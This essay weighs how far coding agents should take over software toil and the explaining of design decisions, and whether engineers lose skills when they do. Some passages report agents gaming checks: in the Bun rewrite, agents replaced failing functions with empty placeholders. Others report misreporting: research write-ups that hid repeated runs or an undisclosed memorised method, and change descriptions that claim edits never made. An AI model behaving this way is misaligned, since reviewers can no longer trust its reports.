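# Automating toil and automating thinking in software work, and the risk of losing skills

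## What toil means, and what engineers explain to one another

In software work, toil is the repetitive labour of keeping a computer service running, such as granting requests for more storage, answering routine alerts and pasting the same commands out of a manual. Engineers have long written programs to automate it. They now also have coding agents, AI systems that read, write, run and test code over many steps under a person's direction. Besides doing chores, agents write the code itself, explain it and sometimes design it. Engineers disagree about how much of that work was ever toil, and some worry that people who hand over the thinking along with the chores will lose skills or never gain them.

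The usual definition of toil comes from Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running and write software to make that easier. *Eliminating Toil*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes toil as work tied to running a live service and lists six traits it tends to have. A task need not have all six, but the more closely it matches them, the more likely it is to be toil.

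Toil is manual, which includes the time a person spends launching a script but not the time the script takes to run. It is repetitive, so doing something for the first or second time is not toil. It is automatable, which for Google means that a machine could do the task as well as a person or that a better design would remove the need for it (a footnote warns against deciding too quickly that a task isn't toil because it calls for judgment). It is tactical, a reaction to an interruption such as a pager alert. It has no enduring value, so the service is in the same state afterwards as before. And it grows in step with the service, so twice the users means twice the work. Google says a well-designed service should be able to grow at least tenfold with no extra work beyond some one-time effort. *Identifying and tracking toil using SRE principles* (Harvieux, 2020) gives everyday examples from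 Google, such as handling requests for bigger quotas and reviewing non-critical alerts.

Much tedious work is not toil. Team meetings, hiring and HR paperwork are overhead, because they aren't directly tied to running a service. Google calls clearing the clutter out of a service's whole alerting configuration grungy, but it isn't toil because it leaves the service better. Harvieux adds that people often mistake complexity for toil. A complicated system can make valuable work feel tedious, and making that system easier to work with is engineering.

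Google aims to keep toil below half of each reliability engineer's time, partly because toil expands to fill the day if nobody limits it, and partly because the company promises recruits that they will not be doing ordinary operations work. On-call duty sets a minimum for potential toil. In each cycle of the rota, an engineer spends one week as the first person to answer alerts and one week as the backup. With six people on the rota, that is 2 weeks in every 6, or 33% of an engineer's time. With eight people, it is 25%. Google's quarterly surveys put the actual average at about 33%, though some engineers report none and others 80%. These figures are rough because engineers estimate their own time.

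Automation has not steadily reduced the number elsewhere. Catchpoint's *SRE Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells monitoring tools, found that reported toil declined gradually between 2020 and 2024 and then rose in 2025. The newest answers suggest that the rise was not temporary. Catchpoint had earlier pointed to a hypothesis from DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, that AI frees up time and teams fill it with more operational work.

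The part of Google's chapter most relevant to the argument about coding agents sorts engineers' work into categories. It defines software engineering as writing or modifying code "in addition to any associated design and documentation work", and systems engineering includes documenting a system in a way that brings a lasting improvement. Writing down a design therefore counts as engineering, which the 50% limit exists to protect. That does not quite settle whether a person has to do it, because a machine could also write documentation of lasting value. Google has begun to act on this possibility, and Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* describes agents that monitor and improve the playbooks engineers follow during an outage.

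### How a change moves through a team

Practice varies a good deal between teams, but a large change often starts with a design document. Industrial Empathy's *Design Docs at Google* describes an informal text, written before coding begins, that sets out the goals, the chosen design and its trade-offs, and the alternatives and why they were rejected. It suggests ten to twenty pages for a larger project and one to three for a small improvement. Colleagues comment on the document, sometimes in a formal meeting with senior engineers, while the design is still easy to change. It later serves as a record, and Google engineers who meet an unfamiliar system often begin by asking for its design doc, even though these documents drift out of date. When there are no trade-offs to weigh, *Design Docs at Google* recommends writing the program without a design document.

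Someone then writes the code on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared codebase untouched, and opens a pull request to propose the change to everyone else. On the hosting site GitHub, a pull request shows the altered lines alongside a discussion and a merge button. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists five roles for pull requests. They group changes for testing and merging, let colleagues inspect them, record who proposed and who approved them, and give outsiders a way to contribute. They also record why someone made the change and why others accepted or refused it.

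Much of that rationale goes into the change description, the text that accompanies the code. Google's *Writing good CL descriptions* (a CL, or changelist, is Google's term for a change) asks authors to say what the change does and why, including any decisions the source code does not reflect. Google gives "Fix bug" as an example of a bad description. The description is meant to help, among others, engineers years from now who can see from the code what it does but not why it exists, and so cannot tell whether it is safe to remove. Chromium, the open-source browser project, also asks contributors to explain what a change does and why. For large changes, it recommends a design document that includes the alternatives.

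Reviewers read the change, ask questions and request corrections. At Google a satisfied reviewer marks it "looks good to me", and by default one such mark is enough to merge it, provided the author has dealt with the comments and the change has the approvals it needs. Merging makes the change part of the code that everyone else builds on. Treude and Baltes cite earlier research in which the main motive for review was to find defects, and sharing knowledge between colleagues was an added benefit.

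### What agents now do along the way

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes earlier AI assistants, which completed a line or a block of code while a developer typed, from agents, which take on entire tasks such as fixing a bug. *Agentic Programming* (2026) describes a routine in which the programmer writes a prompt and the agent edits files, runs the code, checks the test results and continues, often for a long time. The programmer then reviews the result.

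According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent can research a codebase, draft an implementation plan, write the code, run the tests and write the commit messages, which are the short notes saved with each step of a change. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that it can now do this before anyone opens a pull request. The overview lists creating a branch and writing the pull request description among the "manual steps" that take time and may be hard to justify for simple or routine issues. Google's guide, however, treats the description as a permanent record for future engineers and asks for some attention to detail even when the change is small.

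In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that a team at OpenAI built an internal product in five months without writing a line by hand. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote the code, tests and documentation, and the team estimates that this took a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have taken. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) regards code, tests and technical designs as means to an end, and wants people to improve the instructions and checks around the agent instead of inspecting everything it produces.

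More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures don't measure the quality of the pull requests.

How well agents explain their changes is harder to establish. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents and found distinct styles of description. People merged 43% of GitHub Copilot's requests and 82.6% of Codex's, and more structured descriptions were associated with faster responses. But the comparison is observational, and easier tasks could explain part of these differences. Half of the completed Codex requests were merged or closed within about a minute, leaving little time to read a description. The researchers measured the form of descriptions,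 such as length, headings, lists, emoji and polite phrases, but not whether they gave reasons for the changes.

In July 2026 the engineer Kenton Varda barred AI-written change descriptions from the team because they left out reasons. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Varda said the agents' descriptions went over details that any reviewer could see in the code and omitted the broader framing needed to understand it. This was one team's experience with the tools of that summer.

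Agents now review code as well. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a group of agents that looks for bugs in nearly every pull request at the company. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. That figure presumably includes the agents' own comments, so it is a poor measure of how closely people read the code. Anthropic still leaves approval to a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets a team count the AI reviewer's approval towards the number a change needs. Where people do still approve changes, they may check too little because the agent is usually right, which researchers call automation complacency.

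Some toolmakers want to keep the rationale for code changes in saved conversations between developer and agent instead of in the pull request. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about such alternatives, mostly from vendors, maintainers and practitioners. Twenty-two included the complaint that the decisions behind agent-written code go unrecorded, and none reported a test of whether saved sessions help reviewers find defects.

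### A payment that must not happen twice

An invented example shows what can go wrong when a reason is missing. A team runs a payment service. Sometimes a request to charge a customer gets no answer, so the team adds automatic retries that send the request again after a few seconds. If the first request went through and only the answer was lost, the customer would pay twice. To prevent this, the engineer making the change stores a unique label, called a key, with each request. A retry carries the same key, and when the service finds that key already on record, it returns the earlier result without charging the customer again.

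The author had also considered locking the account, which would have blocked any other charge to it until the first one finished, but decided against it. A lock would delay a customer's genuine second purchase, and if the software crashed before releasing the lock, the account would stay locked.

A colleague who opens the file two years later will see a growing table of keys and may well think a lock would be simpler. Nothing in the code explains why the author rejected the lock, or shows that anyone considered one. Colleagues can still learn the reason if the author put it in the change description or a design document, or explained it to a reviewer who remembers. A change of this size might never get a design document, so the description may be the only written record. An agent could write a description that accurately covers the new table, the retry interval and the tests but leaves out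 the lock.

### Skill formation, skill erosion and deskilling

Suppose that agents take over this sort of work on the payment team. A new recruit might approve a dozen changes to the retry code without ever working out why a repeat can charge someone twice. This is a failure of skill formation, because the recruit never acquires the skill in the first place. Skill erosion affects an engineer with fifteen years' experience who could once spot a bad retry scheme unaided but, after years of not having to, no longer can. Deskilling is a change to the job itself. The company rewrites the role so that it only requires somebody to watch the agents and raise the alarm, and hires and pays accordingly.

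Any of these can happen without the others. An engineer may keep a skill that the job no longer requires, or lose one that it still requires. The second is worse when payments fail overnight.

Researchers often use "deskilling" and "skill erosion" interchangeably. *AI as Teammate*, a 2026 paper on medical training, defines "de-skilling" as the wasting away of a skill that the learner used to have, which is skill erosion. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for deciding which tasks to give to AI, describes skill erosion as leading to deskilling, but uses both terms for what happens to one learner. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models eroded skill as an obstacle to giving up AI that grows the longer people have used it, but also uses "deskilling" for experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification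 Bottleneck* (2026) perhaps uses the term most loosely, calling falling scores deskilling and connecting them with Harry Braverman's 1974 work on technology and labour. Its headline drop, from 90.0% to 72.7% on difficult problems, is in people's confidence that they could solve them independently, which can fall without any change in their ability or their jobs.

By contrast, *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) gives learning and erosion separate rates. It is an economic model of a firm that must decide how far to keep workers involved in tasks AI can do. Less involvement means more output now but less skilled workers later. The model assumes that workers who are already as good as the AI keep their skill, however little they practise. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it means the model can't show whether experts lose skill when they practise less.

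Each of these worries needs different evidence. To show that skill formation has failed, a study has to compare beginners who learned with the tool to beginners who learned without it, and test both groups without it. To show skill erosion, a study needs a measure of people's unaided ability from before the tool arrived, or at least a good comparison group. Evidence of deskilling would come from job adverts, pay and the tasks that employers still give to people, and even a very careful test of individual engineers would reveal little about it.

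## The case for automating whatever a machine does as well

People who would automate everything a machine can do as well as a person start from the premise that losing a skill matters only if somebody still needs it. They take their test from Google's definition of toil. Under that test, it doesn't matter how difficult a task is or how long engineers have done it by hand.

Even work that takes judgment can be toil. Google accepts that a task is probably not toil if human judgment is essential to it. But in a footnote, it describes a service that alerts its engineers several times a day, each time with a problem that takes plenty of judgment to resolve. Google blames the design of the service, and counts responding to those alerts as toil until somebody rebuilds it so that the failures stop or the software handles them.

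The test asks what a machine could do, so its answer changes as machines improve. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on work that their research group, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They applied the standards they expect of human work, and the two best models scored 65% on average. When a colleague had earlier tried to hand over their own job, AI failed every task. The two attempts used different tasks, so they don't give a clean trend, but the boundary between what AI can and can't do is clearly moving. It is also getting harder to locate, because the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

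Leaving people with work that a machine could do as well harms both them and their users. Google lists stalled careers, boredom, burnout and the loss of a team's best engineers among the effects of too much toil, and users wait longer for new features. If an agent can write the retry code for a payment service as well as an engineer can, an engineer who writes it anyway to stay in practice spends hours that could have gone to a problem no agent can solve. The recent rise in reported toil suggests that freed hours don't always go to harder problems, but that is a criticism of how companies use the time rather than of automation.

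Not all of this work is toil, since a good change description can help people for years. Someone who favours automation can concede this and still argue that a team gains nothing by having a person write what an agent would write just as well. That argument depends on whether "as well" covers only the finished text or also what the author gets from writing it.

### What compilers and libraries replaced

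Programmers have handed over a lot of work to machines before. The essay *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming* describes how larger organisations once employed programmers and coders separately. The programmer chose the algorithms and data structures and wrote a specification, which the coder turned into code, often on punched cards. Compilers, which translate high-level languages into machine instructions, later took over much of the coder's work, and programmers began writing the code themselves. The essay argues that agents are now taking over the coder's role, while people continue to find out what customers need, design systems and decide what the code should do.

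Libraries, or collections of ready-made code, had a similar effect. An engineer who needs a sorted list or an encrypted connection calls code that somebody else wrote. The people who build compilers and encryption libraries still know how these things work, and that seems to be enough for everybody else. On this view, an engineer in 2030 who can't write a retry scheme unaided will be no worse off than an engineer today who can't write machine code.

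I think the analogy with compilers holds fairly well for the knowledge that becomes unnecessary, because much of what agents now supply is syntax and the correct way to call a library, which programmers used to look up anyway. It holds less well for trust. A compiler is deterministic, so the same source code and settings produce the same output, and programmers rarely need to check it. The language definition also fixes what each line of code must do, so engineers can agree when the compiler gets a line wrong, and one fix corrects the error for every user.

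A request to an agent specifies much less. "Add automatic retries" leaves open what should happen when a retry would charge the customer twice, so the agent has to decide, and it might decide differently tomorrow. Agent-written code is also often new, with only one team to find its faults, whereas thousands of teams run the same encryption library and one of them has probably already hit any given bug.

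The old division of labour gives another reason for caution. The essay quotes Herbert Bennington, who wrote an early account of producing large programs, on the coder's task, which was ideally a mechanical translation but in practice uncovered inconsistencies that sent people back to revise the specification. A compiler rejects some inconsistent programs and reports the error, but an agent may pick one reading of an unclear request and carry on.

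A defender of automation could compare agents with human colleagues instead of compilers. Human programmers aren't deterministic either, and Google's test requires only that the machine do as well as a person. Teams already use tests and reviews to catch human programmers' mistakes. By this comparison, using an agent makes sense if a team can check its work with less effort than doing the work itself. Two large rewrites in 2026 suggest that teams sometimes can.

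### Two rewrites

Engineers have long advised against rewriting a large program from scratch. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how such projects usually go. A team estimates nine months, but colleagues keep adding features to the old program, and the rewrite has to include those too. With luck, the team finishes after about 18 months, and only by freezing new features for the last two.

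Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines to another language, Rust, in 11 days in May. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model, with up to 64 copies of the agent working at once. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year.

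Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old code should map onto Rust, turned the result into a written guide and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two reviewing agents checked each piece of new code, looking only for reasons it was wrong. When something kept going wrong, Sumner changed the instructions and left the agents to redo the work. At one stage, agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, and they stopped doing this after Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. Changing the instructions was the closest the process came to fixing a bug in a compiler, because one correction improved everything the agents wrote afterwards.

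The most important safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. It makes more than a million separate checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed, without skipping or deleting any. Nineteen known faults still got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a Zig assertion runs in every build of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the build that users receive. One such assertion contained a necessary step, so a feature that worked for developers broke for some users.

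The move to Rust is also a small example of the compiler argument. Programmers using Zig must write the code that releases memory, and one of Bun's safeguards was paying close attention. Rust usually releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that had been crashing Bun. About 4% of the new code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees, so someone on the team still needs to know how to manage memory by hand, though they need that skill far less often.

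GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot runtime, the software that runs Copilot's agent sessions and carries out their calls to models and tools, was slower. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, gives Toub's figures: over 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, for around $120,000 in AI usage and roughly three weeks of Toub's own time. Toub thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests and mentions automated tests and human review.

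GitHub promoted the Copilot runtime's migration to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) calls that true only in a narrow sense, because teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work. Jovanović adds that no human read all 800,000 lines. In Sumner's case, a person read a lot of the new code beside the old, but mostly checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies.

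Both projects were translations, which suit agents unusually well. According to Engineer's Codex, the existing application acts as the specification, although agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. *What's in a codebase?* argues that a codebase is the most faithful specification a product has, because it is what users and engineers deal with. A new product has no such specification, and no test can settle in advance how a screen should feel to use or whether a feature needs to exist.

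At least at Bun, the people in charge also understood the code the agents were translating. Sumner had written the first version by hand over a year, and says that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust. Neither rewrite is evidence about whether a team could direct such work after five years of leaving the code to agents.

### Showing that a change works

Agents could also take over explanation, and in some cases they clearly should. *Generating AI Descriptions of Automated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a library that connects programs to the messaging service Slack. Whenever Slack changes its interface, a scheduled job regenerates part of the library and opens a pull request. The description used to be "Update API" and the date, so reviewers learned nothing from it. An AI model now reads the changed lines and lists what is new. The new description is better, and no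 reasoning was lost because nobody had thought about the design of these changes.

Other engineers have agents put evidence into pull requests instead of prose. Richard (2026), in *What My Pull Requests Look Like Now*, says that most review time goes into rebuilding what the author has already seen. If the author writes that a page now displays properly on a phone, the reviewer has to open both versions at the same width to check. An agent can take the two screenshots in minutes, so Richard's pull requests include them for visual changes, cropped identically to show the same part of the page before and after. For a bug, the pull request shows what each version did with the same input. For a claim about speed, the agent measures the same workload on both versions more than once.

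One of these pull requests fixed a website assistant that couldn't read long text pasted by users. It included both versions' word-for-word answers to the same question about the same text. The answers showed that the fix worked and revealed a second bug, a mislabelled file, that a sentence announcing the fix would not have mentioned. Another pull request moved the assistant to a cheaper model. In a test on six typical questions, the new model was 2.6 times faster and 12 times cheaper, with no loss of quality.

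Evidence of this sort shows that a change works, but usually not why the author chose it. On the payment team from the earlier example, an agent could send the same charge twice and show that the customer paid once. A colleague reading this two years later would know that the keys work but not why nobody used a lock. Agents might help here too, since trying out a rejected design now takes little work. Someone would first have to think of the lock, but an agent could then build that version, record how long it delays a genuine second purchase, and put the result in the description.

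*If code is cheap, intent is the currency* describes a way to get such reasons from the author. The writer gives an agent standing instructions to read a change and work out its purpose before writing the commit message, and to ask the author if the code doesn't make the purpose clear. The essay contrasts a message that lists a new function and eight tests with one explaining that the change stops a single disconnection from stalling everything downstream. The agent has also begun to suggest splitting changes that serve several purposes.

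I think this is the best version of automated explanation, because the author supplies the reason and the agent does the writing. But the instructions tell the agent to ask only when the purpose is unclear, and it may infer a plausible purpose from the code that isn't the author's. An agent reading the payment code would correctly conclude that the keys prevent double charging, so it would have no reason to ask about locks.

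### Whether agents explain as well as people do

The human standard for commit messages is low. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 with human ones. A language model graded samples of the commit messages out of ten, and the median was 4 for agents and 2 for people. Agents also scored higher on how closely a message matches the code, 0.72 to 0.68. People scored slightly higher on summarising a whole pull request, 0.88 to 0.86.

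To measure how closely a message matches the code, the researchers had a model generate a message from the altered lines alone, then scored the real message by its similarity to the generated one. A message that restates the code will score well, while one that gives a reason the code doesn't show may score worse.

That is close to the complaint behind Kenton Varda's July 2026 ban on AI-written descriptions. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Varda called them "worse than useless" for reviewing and extended the ban to issue reports. Lahtinen (2026) had made a similar plea two weeks earlier in *Please keep code descriptions simple*. Lahtinen, a developer of the KDE desktop software who has ADHD, finds long descriptions hard to take in and wants a short account of why something changed.

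Four months after Varda's ban, *Hide your slop PR descriptions* (Willison, 2026) gave a more favourable account. Willison, a software developer who makes most changes through coding agents, finds the pull request descriptions they write accurate and comprehensive, covering the problem, the solution and the steps taken to verify it. But Willison also finds them too long, and is put off by any text, including Willison's own, that takes longer to read than it took to produce. Willison's pull requests now open with a short passage that tells a human reader what the change is for, sometimes with a screenshot, followed by the agent's full text in a collapsed section labelled with the model's name.

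Sometimes Willison picks the opening sentence from the agent's text instead of writing it. A person still judges what is worth reading, even when the agent wrote the words. This is encouraging for people who want to automate explanation, because it reduces the human part to perhaps a minute of selection.

Varda and Willison may disagree because agents improved between July and November, or because the two work differently. Willison refines each pull request with the agent until the feature is complete, so the agent has a long conversation to draw on. Varda was reviewing other people's changes, and their agents may have had much less to draw on. The two accounts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

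Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked whether descriptions matched the code in 23,247 pull requests by 2025-generation coding agents, and flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched. In a sample they classified by hand, the most common fault was a description claiming changes that the agent had not made. Their automatic method found only about 55% of the mismatches that people had identified in a test set, so the true share is probably higher. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another, which suggests that better tools can remove much of the problem.

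The most worrying evidence comes from research write-ups. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new method for training AI. Neither came close to a recent human method they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for Sol's slower training, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

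Both write-ups also made old ideas look new. Owen and Bye note that nothing in them was directly untrue, but the texts left out that the methods were unhelpful or already existed, and the researchers had to check everything themselves. An agent describing a code change, such as a bug fix, has less to boast about than one writing a research report. But it is still reporting on whether its own work succeeded, and a careful reader can miss an omission more easily than a false statement.

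### What better models would fix

Better models seem likely to fix excessive length and poor framing, provided that the agent has the conversation in which the author explained the purpose. Claims about changes that never happened should also become rarer, and a second program can check for them.

Better models will not necessarily write more honest reports. Two newer models in the same Epoch AI experiment showed signs of having memorised the human method, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, based its entry on that method without saying so. A more capable model might write a more convincing account of a weak result. Sumner's reviewing agents suggest a partial remedy, in which one agent writes the description and another, with access to the full record of the work, looks for what it leaves out. Most of the published examples concern bugs in code, so it is unclear how well this would work on omissions.

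The comparison should also include the effort of checking the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Evidence in the pull request should reduce this effort, and more reliable agents should reduce it further.

A better model cannot recover a reason that nobody had. If an engineer asks for retries and accepts the first design that passes the tests, an agent that asks why there is no lock will get no useful answer. The agent could work out a good reason and the engineer could approve it, but the engineer would then be agreeing with an argument, not making the choice. A better model also cannot take responsibility for a change. Richard begins every pull request with a line stating what Richard contributed and whether Richard has reviewed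 the code yet, and a reviewer would want to know that however good the agent was.

A last objection is that if writing a description makes engineers think, those who hand the job to an agent miss that thinking, even when the agent's description is perfect.

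## The case that explaining a design decision is part of making it

The worry that engineers skip some thinking when an agent explains their work does not depend on agents writing badly. It rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Only someone who knows why a program is the way it is can change it safely.
2. The code does not contain all of that knowledge.
3. Stating the reasons for a decision exposes gaps in them.
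4. So an engineer who hands the explanation to a machine skips part of the thinking, even when the machine's text is better.

People who favour automating explanation can accept the first two steps, because an agent could record the reasons a team needs to keep. But they have to either reject the claim that stating reasons exposes gaps or argue that engineers can find those gaps some other way.

### Naur's theory of a program

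In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, and that the program and its documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory, for example, a person who knows that force equals mass times acceleration must also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise similar cases.

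A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the real world and why it is the way it is. The programmer can also see which existing feature a requested change resembles. If someone asked the payment team from the earlier example for automatic refunds, an engineer with the theory would notice that losing the response to a refund request raises the same problem as losing the response to a charge, and would reuse the keys.

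In Naur's main case, a group he calls A wrote a compiler. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly extended version of the language, and got A's code, full documentation and personal advice. B's programmers proposed ways to add the extensions, and A reviewed them. Several major proposals ignored facilities that A's documentation discussed at length, and used patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made that structure useless.

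The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not imagine what further documentation would help. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance, but regularly hit problems that the producer's programmers solved easily.

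Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He called it "strictly impossible" to revive a program from its documentation alone, and thought a new team should usually discard the old program text and solve the problem from scratch. He thought people joining an existing team should work closely with those who already have the theory, as a music student learns from a teacher.

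Naur's claim about documentation has long been disputed. Miller, in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who agreed that programming is theory building but believed better documentation could convey everything needed to maintain a program. Sweigart (2025), in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"*, suspects that documentation falls short because organisations neglect it once the software works. Miller defends Naur by noting that a person could know every fact about juggling and still be unable to juggle. This shows that a document is not a theory, but a reader might build one from a good document.

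The argument for explaining decisions depends only on the weaker claim that documents usually leave important things out. Naur's cases support that claim, though they are anecdotes, and he drew his conclusion only for certain kinds of large programs. They give less reason to write better descriptions, since group B had plenty of documentation and still went wrong. *Holding A Theory*, by codepoetics, suggests that B's programmers had the information but couldn't tell which parts mattered. If so, a short note from someone who knows what matters could be more useful than a complete one.

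### What the record leaves out

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, read the commit messages, pull requests, bug reports, review comments and code comments linked to 63 changes in five open-source Java projects. They found the goal of 61 changes and the need behind 34, but a rejected alternative for only 9. Developers may have discussed other alternatives in chats or on mailing lists, which the study did not cover, and some small changes may have had no serious alternative. Even so, a reader searching such records for why the payment team has no lock would probably not find the reason.

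An agent that sees only the code change cannot fill this gap. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models the commit messages and altered lines from 30 changes and asked them to state the design decision behind each one, which the developers had recorded elsewhere. One researcher read all 60 answers from the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, and found that many described the change but not the reason for it. Showing the model examples of good answers made its answers shorter but didn't supply the missing reasons. Karan and colleagues expect the problem to outlast these models, because the material the models receive usually doesn't include the reason.

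An agent sometimes supplies a reason for a decision even when it doesn't know the real one. Osmani (2026), in *The Intent Debt*, imagines a program that waits 300 milliseconds before responding to a user's input. The delay might be a deliberate design choice, the result of a measurement, or a number somebody typed once and never looked at again. Osmani expects a model to invent a confident explanation, which is worse than admitting it doesn't know. Krishnan (2026), in *Commit Description as a Thinking Tool*, also finds this dangerous, because somebody will later mistake the invented reason for the real one.

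An agent that had read the team's discussion rejecting the lock could report the reason accurately. Krishnan accepts this but still writes every commit message by hand, because an accurate message does not show that the person submitting the change understands it.

### Storey's three debts

Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes missing records from missing understanding. Storey, who studies software teams at the University of Victoria in Canada, taught a course in which student teams built products over a semester. By week eight, one team could not make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey looked into it with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

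Engineers already used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey adds two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, and it exists in people. Intent debt exists in documents and other records, and builds up when a team fails to write down its goals, constraints and reasons.

The payment service could have each of these kinds of debt separately. If the code that handles keys is tangled, that is technical debt. If the code is clean but nobody on the team can say what would happen without the keys, that is cognitive debt. If the original author knows why there is no lock but never wrote it down, the team has intent debt, which will become a problem when the author leaves.

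Each debt tends to cause the others. Newcomers cannot learn reasons that nobody recorded, engineers who don't understand a system make poor changes to it, and messy code is harder to understand. Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, while the other two grow faster because agents produce code more quickly than teams can understand it.

Storey warns that agent-written explanations can make cognitive debt harder to detect, because a team with a full set of documents appears to understand its system. She distinguishes cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands a defined task to a tool such as a spell-checker, from cognitive surrender, in which a person accepts a tool's answers with little scrutiny. Asking an agent to describe a change could be either. It saves time if the engineer could have explained the change, but otherwise the engineer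 is hiding a gap in their understanding, possibly without realising it.

Osmani is more optimistic about cognitive debt, because an engineer who doesn't understand some code can ask an agent to explain it. The agent can explain what the code does, but the engineer still has to guess at reasons that nobody wrote down. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents Storey's follow-up tool, which offers guided paths through a project that connect users' needs, design decisions, code and tests. AI looks for stops that have gone out of date and suggests new ones, while people decide what matters and put the story together.

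Storey's main example is one student team, and she does not measure any of the debts. Some practitioners told her that recording intent isn't worth the effort because a team can reconstruct whatever it needs later. But experienced engineers report the same trouble as the students. Willison (2026), for example, generated whole features from prompts without reviewing the code and got lost in his own projects.

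### Why the author should write, and why the reviewer wants it

In September 2026, the company behind Laravel, a framework for building websites, published a post that applies this to everyday work, *Why I think we should write our own PR descriptions*. The post concedes that agents are very good at writing code and usually write far more comprehensive pull request (PR) descriptions than the developer would. It still asks developers to write the descriptions themselves, because writing makes the author understand the change and the reviewer needs context that only a person can give.

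Writing the description tests whether the author understands the change. The author has to say what changed and why, whether it has consequences that the altered lines don't show, and what the reviewer needs to know. An author who can't do this without asking the agent to explain its own work should spend more time with the change. The post calls the danger "Claude confidence". The agent makes a change, runs some tests and reports that everything is correct and ready to ship. It is often right, but the author can easily adopt its confidence without any grounds.

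The post's criticism of how agents' descriptions serve reviewers is much the same as Kenton Varda's. In the post's example, a developer makes a change that stops users from deleting a workspace that is still running software. The agent's description lists a new check, a new error type and the tests. In the developer's version, the developer explains that deletion currently leaves the running software in a broken state, and that they considered cleaning it up automatically but thought it safer to make users do it first. The developer also admits doubts about one choice and asks the reviewer to look at it.

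These two reasons support different remedies. An agent that attended every meeting and knew all of the author's doubts could give reviewers everything they need, but the author might still not understand the change. An engineer who wrote a careful explanation, found a mistake while writing it, and then deleted the text would have got the full benefit of writing it, but the reviewer would have nothing to read. Varda's ban was about what reviewers need, while Krishnan writes mainly to check Krishnan's own understanding.

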